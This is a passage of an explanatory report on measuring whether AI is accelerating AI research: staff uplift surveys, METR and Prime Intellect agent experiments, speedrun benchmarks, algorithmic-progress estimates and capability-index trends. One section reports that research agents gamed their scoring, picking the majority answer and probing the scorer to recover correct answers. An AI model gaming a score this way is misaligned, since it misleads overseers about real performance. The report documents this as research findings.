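The trend also depends on a small and uncertain starting value. Anthropic's staff reported a 50 percent gain in August 2025, about seven months before the Mythos Preview poll. If the starting value is 1.5x instead of 1.25x, uplift minus one grew sixfold, and its doubling time rises from two months to 2.7. The surveys differ in who answered and what respondents estimated, so part of the increase may come from those differences.

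The October figure fits the corrected trend surprisingly well. Uplift rose from 4x in March to 12x in October, so uplift minus one rose from 3 to 11, doubling every 3.7 months. But an emoji vote is too weak to confirm a forecast, and all the reasons for a growing bias apply to it.

A measured comparison between two models suggests a smaller increase. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Claude model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI and the same task, participants didn't have to imagine working without AI and couldn't choose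 work that suited it.

If Opus 4.6 made people 2.5 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in February, a further factor of 1.8 would bring Fable 5 to 4.5x. Fable 5 would reach 12x only if the uplift from Opus 4.6 had been 6.7x. The model staff voted on in October may have been stronger than Fable 5, and a pilot with one task cannot represent a researcher's whole job. But the task has a clear goal and a score that an agent can check for itself, so a better model should help more with it than with most research.

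## Tests of AI on research problems with a measurable score

In METR's comparison of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, a person directed the agent. In other experiments, agents work alone on the whole problem for hours or days, and researchers compare their scores with what people achieved. Researchers can give the same problem to every new model, but the problem must have a score that a computer can calculate, and much of AI research has no such score.

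### Speeding up a small training run

Anthropic repeatedly tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, and Data Science Dojo reports a figure of 69.61 times for Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

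Anthropic says the 52-fold result does not mean that real training would speed up as much, which would cut a 90-day run to under two days. It says the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. For example, code that does every calculation ten times becomes ten times faster when someone deletes the repeats, but engineers removed that kind of waste from the labs' main training code long ago. The test is also tiny and, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, runs on ordinary processors rather than the specialised chips that labs use for training.

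Claude's 52-fold gain is 13 times a person's fourfold gain, but that also doesn't mean Claude is 13 times as productive. If each further fourfold gain took a person as long as the first, they would need 11 to 23 hours to reach 52-fold. The actual time is probably longer, since the easiest gains usually come first.

Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task in under a year is a large improvement in one research skill. The company has since stopped relying on such tests, and it did not run its automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 because recent models had already passed the highest human baselines on many of them.

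### Weak models supervising strong ones

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents had to come up with the research ideas as well. The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

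gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's own score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is the strong model's score after training with only the weak model's help. If W is 60 percent and C is 80 percent, a method that gets the strong model to 70 percent has recovered half the gap between W and C.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour. By that estimate, the agents recovered much more for similar money, but they also worked about seven times as many hours and could try any method, while the people only tuned existing ones.

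People chose the problem, wrote the scoring rule and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. When the researchers left out those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times the human result. Prescribing a detailed workflow made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from running quick checks before resource-intensive experiments.

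The agents found several ways to cheat. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, ignoring the weak model. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. The researchers disqualified the cheating they caught. Even without cheating, agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whichever version scored best, so some of the 97 percent may be luck.

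The best method carried over to other small-scale problems, recovering 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding. The second-best recovered 75 percent in maths but made coding worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their own simple implementation was at fault. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the method used in this test the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78 percent. The test provides no evidence that the agents' ideas work at production scale, though one failed attempt can't rule it out.

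A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared agents with more people. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery, by training them. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each. On average, the agents took six hours to surpass the best human method. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than models without that training on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

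The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, however, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per fault and kept the best. The experiment mostly shows the value of trying many methods cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a person. In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. This result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 one, though it covers only the faults in the study.

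### The expenditure horizon

In all these comparisons, people and agents had different amounts of time and money. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that expresses both in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only when the budget is smaller than that.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is far smaller than frontier training but has some relevance to it, since it produced Muon, a now widely used procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training.

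To estimate what progress costs people, METR asked two prolific contestants how long six of their records had taken. They reported 142 hours for a combined gain of 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. After also having an AI judge estimate the work behind other records, METR settled on 16 hours per 1 percent, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500. The real cost is probably higher, because METR left out roughly 500 more hours that one contestant had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contestants reported spending directly on a record.

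METR then started six models from the record of March 2026, a time of 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chips over five days. It plotted each agent's best time against the money spent so far. The horizon is the budget B at which this curve meets the human line:

agent's gain in percent = B / $2,500

Opus 4.8 and a person would both have gained about 1.3 percent after spending $3,300. For GPT-5.5, the gains were equal at $2,300. With the full $10,000, a person would be expected to gain about 4 percent, while Opus 4.8 finished at about 1.5 percent. METR suspects that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. If so, a second run would mostly find the same ones and would not double the agent's gain.

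GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Both had appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR ran the final code again. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will partly be selecting lucky runs. If the time varies around 86 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and an agent tries 100 changes that make no difference, the fastest run will typically be about 0.75 seconds below the average, which looks like a gain of almost 1 percent. When an agent claimed progress, METR therefore ran its solution at least 40 more times. Any lab that lets agents run thousands of experiments has the same problem and has to use compute on repeat runs to solve it.

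The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, so the horizon is a poor guide to how much money an agent would save. The gains, about 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 1 percent for GPT-5.5, don't depend on that assumption. They equal one or two typical human contributions in a contest where people have put in about 1,650 hours.

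The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would help little on other models. Some changes were too brittle to accept, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

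On the other hand, METR's setup probably made the agents look expensive. The agents had 32 chips available at all times, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most runs' cost. METR thinks a more economical setup would lower the cost but not raise the largest gain by much. The starting code also included some improvements that AI had already found, which left fewer for the agents.

### What the horizon misses

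The method measures agents working alone, but researchers at the labs direct agents and build on what the agents find. How much this matters depends on the work. One NanoGPT record took a contestant 16 hours, nearly all of it spent tuning settings, which is what agents mostly did in METR's runs. Another took 25 hours, about 20 of them spent exploring ideas that mostly failed, so an agent that took over the remaining tuning would have saved at most about a fifth of the time.

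A person working with an agent could achieve much more than either could alone for the same money, and the expenditure horizon would not show it. People could also do worse with AI than without it, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial. METR would like to compare people with and without AI at each level of spending, but says this is hard to organise.

It also suggests a measure closer to how a lab might combine agents and people. The lab would use the agent until spending the next dollar on a person would bring a larger gain, then switch. If an agent found a 1 percent gain for $1,000 and then slowed down, and the same gain would have cost $2,500 from people, the lab would have saved $1,500. This measure still leaves out any benefit from people and agents working together on one idea.

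### Results with newer models

Agents have improved quickly on this kind of problem. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for one NanoGPT record and asked them to reproduce the next. Without hints, the agents recovered no more than 20 percent of the human speed-up.

In August 2026 Prime Intellect, an AI company, published 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record at the time was 2,600. Fable 5 reduced the number to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82 percent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 percent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent. These results are best cases, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one.

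Closing a gap to the human record is easier than beating the record, because the improvements are known to exist. The agents had no internet access, but they may have remembered some of these improvements from their training data. METR found this in an earlier set of runs that started from a 2024 record. Opus 4.7 explicitly applied "known speedrun improvements" in those runs, and METR discarded the results. None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method.

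Most models found similar ideas but differed in how carefully they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash caused by their own bug as evidence against it. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately and found some that helped together. Earlier agents had trouble staying on task. In runs Prime Intellect described earlier, Opus kept stopping and Codex could spend hours tuning the same settings.

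METR has tested even newer models on a version of the speedrun with a limited budget. In September, METR (2026) found Mythos 5.1 much better at this than Fable 5 or Opus 5, but thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The same model was below expert level on an open-ended research project and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR suspects that much real AI research is more like these two tasks, because feedback is scarcer and harder to get than in most tests. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", again mainly because of the speedrun, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text.

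Anthropic has tried to build a more realistic test, called CoBench, from problems its engineers have already solved. The model gets the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at the time, and has to find what caused the problem. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 fell short. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

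### Gains in the labs' own systems

A more direct test is whether AI has improved the systems that labs use. The best-known example comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes many versions of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Gemini's training uses kernels, small programs that each carry out one kind of calculation on a chip. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one of these kernels 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

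Amdahl's law explains why making the kernel 23 percent faster cut total training time by only 1 percent. A kernel that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time, so this one must have taken up about 5 percent of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent.

A 1 percent saving on a frontier training run is worth a lot of money but is a small part of normal progress. A lab whose efficiency triples every year, like the hypothetical one used earlier, gains 1 percent about every three days, or about 110 times a year. AI's effect on that pace depends on how many such gains it finds and how many of them people would have missed.

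Later tools for speeding up kernels face the same limit. The chipmaker AMD built its 2026 tool, GEAK v4, to rank the bottlenecks in a whole workload first, and to work on a kernel only if speeding it up would make a real difference. *GEAK v4* reports average speed-ups of 2.21 and 2.72 times on two sets of individual kernels, and 1.33 times on "head" kernels, apparently those that matter most to the workload. These are AMD's own figures, and they cover running finished models, not training new ones.

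Large gains reported inside a lab can also turn out to be smaller when someone checks them. Staff at Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with several major successes in its first weeks of internal use, but in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that "early claims of large AI-attributable wins have not held up".

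## Whether algorithmic progress is speeding up in the public record

If AI has sped up research on training methods, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance should be falling faster now than before labs had useful coding agents. Outsiders can look for this change in published models and public contests, and some of these records go back more than a decade.

### Measuring the rate

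One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track how fast the least training compute needed to reach it falls. If the lowest amount used by any model was 1,000 units as of January 2023 and 250 as of January 2025, the requirement halved every year. This method is unreliable because few models land on any given level. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) illustrates the problem with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be an absurd 5^12, or 244 million times.

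The other way is to fit one equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well they predict the next piece of text in standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. The starting point is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

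L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, both growing at a steady rate with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

effective N = N·e^(n(Y − Y₀)), effective D = D·e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so efficiency grows at the rate n + d, and the compute needed for a fixed error halves every ln 2/(n + d) years. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

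For a halving time of h months, the yearly gain in efficiency is:

yearly gain = 2^(12/h)

With h = 8.4 months, there are 12/8.4 = 1.43 halvings a year, which gives a yearly factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. The ends of the interval correspond to yearly factors of 1.8 and 6.3. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got a much wider one, from 1.5 to 64, around a central estimate of about 3.

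Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic gains compounded to about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the physical compute used in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold. They note that no models in their data directly show an algorithmic gain that large.

### A few innovations and a lot of compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find those gains by experiment. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. The comparison went back to LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, which transformers began to replace in 2017. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying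 the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested, the total was still below a factor of 100.

Most of the missing gains turned out to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023:

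| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| from LSTMs to early transformers | 352x |
| a better balance between model size and training data | 3.7x |
| everything else they counted | 2.6x |
| total | about 3,360x |

Because the gains multiply, their shares must be calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that is twice as efficient as its predecessor in a small training run and a thousand times as efficient in one ten billion times larger. A lab could adopt such a method once, make no further changes to its algorithms, and still appear to make algorithmic progress every year as its training runs grew.

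The choice of comparison model can even determine whether any progress is measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" models, in which only part of the network processes each word. Compared with an LSTM, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they stay twice as efficient from year to year, so the measured growth rate is zero. The measured rate could therefore rise because labs started buying chips faster, even if researchers were finding new methods no faster than before.

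The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they tried to explain. They suggest that better data or many small innovations could fill the gap, but they ran no experiments on data and included nothing after 2023. Their result gives good reason to distrust a simple reading of the older estimate, but it is weaker evidence for the exact shares.

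### Newer estimates

Estimates that include more recent models are mostly higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a gain of about 6 times a year. For each capability level, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights gives the 60 in the title, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The median slope is about 16 times a year.

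Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, tracks how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware, about 1.3 times a year, leaves a gain of about 3 times a year. This figure is for the cost of running models, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that it agrees closely with the 2024 estimate for training.

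| Source | What it estimates | Yearly gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x, as recalculated |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pre-training at growing budgets, 2012 to 2023 | about 2.1x | none |
| *The Price of Progress* | running open-weight models | about 3x | none |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly pre-training | about 6x | 2x to 50x |
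| MIRI | catching up with an earlier model | 16x (median) or 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess in 2026 | about 10x | 2x to 50x |

The last row is a guess by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study. Ho says it might change "depending on the day and what I had for breakfast".

The estimates differ in method as well as date, so the rise from 3 to 10 or more does not by itself show an acceleration. Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, whereas some newer estimates also capture part of the training that follows. MIRI's estimate is for catching up, which can be quick because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute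 used to train the larger model, and such copying does not advance the frontier. Ho thinks progress may well have sped up in recent years, but nobody has shown it by applying one method to both periods.

### Why a change in the rate is hard to detect

If AI made algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, the halving time would fall from 8.4 to 5.6 months, which is still within Ho and colleagues' original interval. Ho and colleagues estimated that interval from more than a decade of models, but anyone looking for an effect of coding agents has only the models released since about 2025.

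Ho and colleagues looked for an earlier change by splitting their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and comparing the halving times before and after. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was large only for the 2017 split. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warn that their test is too weak to rule out a smaller one.

Some of the uncertainty would remain even with more data. The fitted equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods on a given date. But a lab with more chips may also have better researchers, and the two advantages are hard to separate with this equation. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

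Labs also disclose less than they used to, and nobody can calculate how efficiently a model was trained without knowing its training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* omits proprietary models that have no good compute estimate, and its author expects this to make the result too low. Many of the omitted models come from the labs where an effect of AI on research would show up first.

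Training data is another difficulty, because most of these methods count better data as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and the open model OLMo-2 with improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025. The data contributed more, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Progress from better data can still reflect AI's help, because labs already use models to prepare training data. AI may be improving the next model that way even where it does little to speed up researchers' coding.

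Reasoning models also make algorithmic progress harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that on some benchmarks, the first ones brought a gain equivalent to about ten times more training compute. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, but labs publish too little about the compute this uses for anyone to estimate a trend. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. If a model needs a tenth of the training compute to reach a score but writes twenty times as much text per answer, calling it ten times as efficient ignores the extra compute it uses to answer.

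### METR's study of public discoveries

Public contests and open-source projects avoid some of these problems because the target stays fixed, and often the hardware does too. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush (METR, August 2026), looks for a change in trend around January 2026 in data from such contests and projects. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

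Across seven series on algorithms, Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration. One of the cleanest series tracks Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. A third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same old version on one machine, so any gain comes from better software. Since 2013, Stockfish has gained about 675 points in Elo, the standard measure of chess strength. The gain averages around 50 points a year, with no sign of a recent increase in the rate. Developers credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster.

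Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as scheduling, has not been improving faster either. Its maker tests each yearly version on the same machine and the same problems. The four releases from 2022 to 2025 were 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent faster than their predecessors, a combined factor of about 1.4. The company did not credit AI in any of the release announcements. Because there is only one release a year, the data would not yet show an effect that began in 2026.

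Another series comes from the theory of matrix multiplication. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to some power, and mathematicians try to prove that a lower power is enough. The lowest proven power fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024. People found all six improvements, and by the time of METR's study, AI had improved methods for matrices of particular sizes but not this general bound.

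The series closest to frontier research is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. By August 2026 it had five contributions attributed to AI, which made up a fairly small share of total progress. Records had come regularly since September 2025, after eight months with few. METR thinks contestants could have used AI without saying so. If they did, AI may be responsible for part of that recovery. In a similar contest to train an image classifier, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record by about 23 percent, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

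Reports of software vulnerabilities look completely different:

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by August 5 | at least 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 26 |

At that pace, cURL would finish the year with about 75 reports, eight times as many as in 2025. The increase is smaller among severe flaws, and much smaller among flaws that attackers are known to have used. The security company VulnCheck counted 10 percent more of those in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while all reported vulnerabilities rose 45 percent. The many minor flaws are still real discoveries, but the raw count exaggerates the change.

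METR judged that progress in mathematics had probably sped up too, though less clearly. Cunningham and Rush counted three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped solve in 2026, but called this weak evidence.

### Why algorithms lag behind

METR offers four possible reasons for the difference. People may have spent more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million in free model use for finding and fixing them. AI may be better suited to that work than to improving algorithms. Labs may keep their discoveries about AI training secret. Finally, poor records can hide a real acceleration.

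Secrecy matters most for frontier labs, though METR notes that they have announced some internal gains. OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made its models more than 15 percent more efficient at generating text. Contestants may also have had weaker tools than Anthropic's own staff, because the company limited how much the public version of Fable 5 would help with building frontier models.

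But secrecy can't explain the whole pattern. Labs have little reason to hide an improvement to a chess engine, and people who enter public contests want their records known. Low spending is a plausible explanation for Stockfish but less so for NanoGPT. METR quotes the researcher Jerry Tworek, who said people had used many tokens on that contest with "not much coming out of it yet". METR calls the result somewhat puzzling, because researchers reported in January 2026 that a simple AI method had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

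Part of the explanation may be how each field counts success. Every new vulnerability counts, and there are thousands of programs to search, whereas an algorithm enters the record only if it beats all previous ones. If good ideas are scarce, AI could help researchers try ideas much faster and still produce only a modest rise in records. Frontier training is more like the search for record-setting algorithms, although a lab's systems have many more parts to improve than a small contest does.

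The data also end in August 2026, and records arrive a few at a time, with long gaps, so these series could reveal a doubling in the pace of progress more easily than a 20 percent increase. They make it unlikely that AI had transformed public work on algorithms by mid-2026, but they can't rule out a moderate gain there or a larger one inside the labs.

### The break of 2024 in capability scores

Capability scores show a clear acceleration, but it came early, in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

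From 149 models dated December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI selected the 17 that set a new high score when they came out. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date, trying 5,000 dates and choosing the one with the smallest errors. To see how much the result depended on particular models, it repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one had a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 3.1, and the date of the break could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. The two-line fit usually beat a single line even after a penalty for its extra complexity, but Epoch AI did not compare it with a smooth curve that speeds up gradually. Scores from before 2023, which help set the slow early rate, are also very uncertain.

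Progress on METR's time horizon accelerated by a smaller amount, 40 percent, in October 2024. In a later analysis of four metrics, Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores had risen about two to three times as fast as other models' scores, on top of a one-time jump. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and labs can easily apply reinforcement learning. On the one metric without an acceleration, models get only five attempts at writing code and cannot use outside tools.

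Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, objects that this acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were of real help to researchers. The dates support him. Even the latest date in Epoch AI's interval, August 2024, is before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and METR's first trial found that experienced developers were slower with AI in the first half of that year. Coding agents therefore cannot have caused the acceleration, though models may have helped a little by generating training data.

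Popst suggests that labs were instead scaling up new methods from a very low starting point, which would make the acceleration temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning used only a small part of a lab's compute, the lab could expand it many times over at little cost. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the lab's total compute, so the post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. If capabilities keep rising at the faster rate after that, something else must be sustaining them, and AI's help with research would be one of several candidates.

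Any speedup from AI on top of the 2024 break would be hard to detect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), estimated in the spring that AI was making overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. That would raise the index's growth from 15.5 points a year to 18.6. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the rate since the break runs from 13 to 18 points, so it would take well over a year of new models to distinguish that increase from noise, and longer to show that AI had caused it.

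## Measurements of how fast the labs' models are improving

Outsiders can test a model only after its developer releases it. The labs also have scores for unreleased models, and they know how much compute and staff time went into each model. In autumn 2026, METR used such data to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, while Google DeepMind used its own data and reported no significant acceleration of its research.

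### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list of what it studied, which includes results from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

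Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

News reports left out some of these limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR made its comparison with the average pace over 19 months, and only for tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. That period began at about the time the public index sped up in 2024, so the acceleration METR found is in addition to that earlier one.

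### How AECI combines test scores

Once most models score close to 100 percent on a benchmark, it can no longer show which is better. A long-run trend therefore has to link many benchmarks of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise once capability approaches that difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, and the resulting C is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, also covers models the company has not released.

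On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50 percent, one at 150 would score 88 percent, and one at 160 would score 98 percent. The first ten points of added capability raise the score by 38 percentage points, and the next ten raise it by only 10.

Small errors therefore matter much more near the top. On this benchmark, the difference between 50 and 51 percent corresponds to 0.2 points of capability, and the difference between 98 and 99 percent to 3.5 points. A few badly written questions could make a strong model look months more or less advanced than it is. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score near the maximum. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models'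 abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Comparing two slopes

METR fitted one trend to AECI scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since then, and compared how steeply they rise:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR's main analysis found that the recent rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, uses a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which by METR's ratio implies an earlier rate of about 15. At that earlier rate, the past year's gains would have taken almost two years.

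METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. Without these dates, the trend would omit a model that staff used for six months but the public never got, even though that model might have helped build the next one.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the shape of the curve. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

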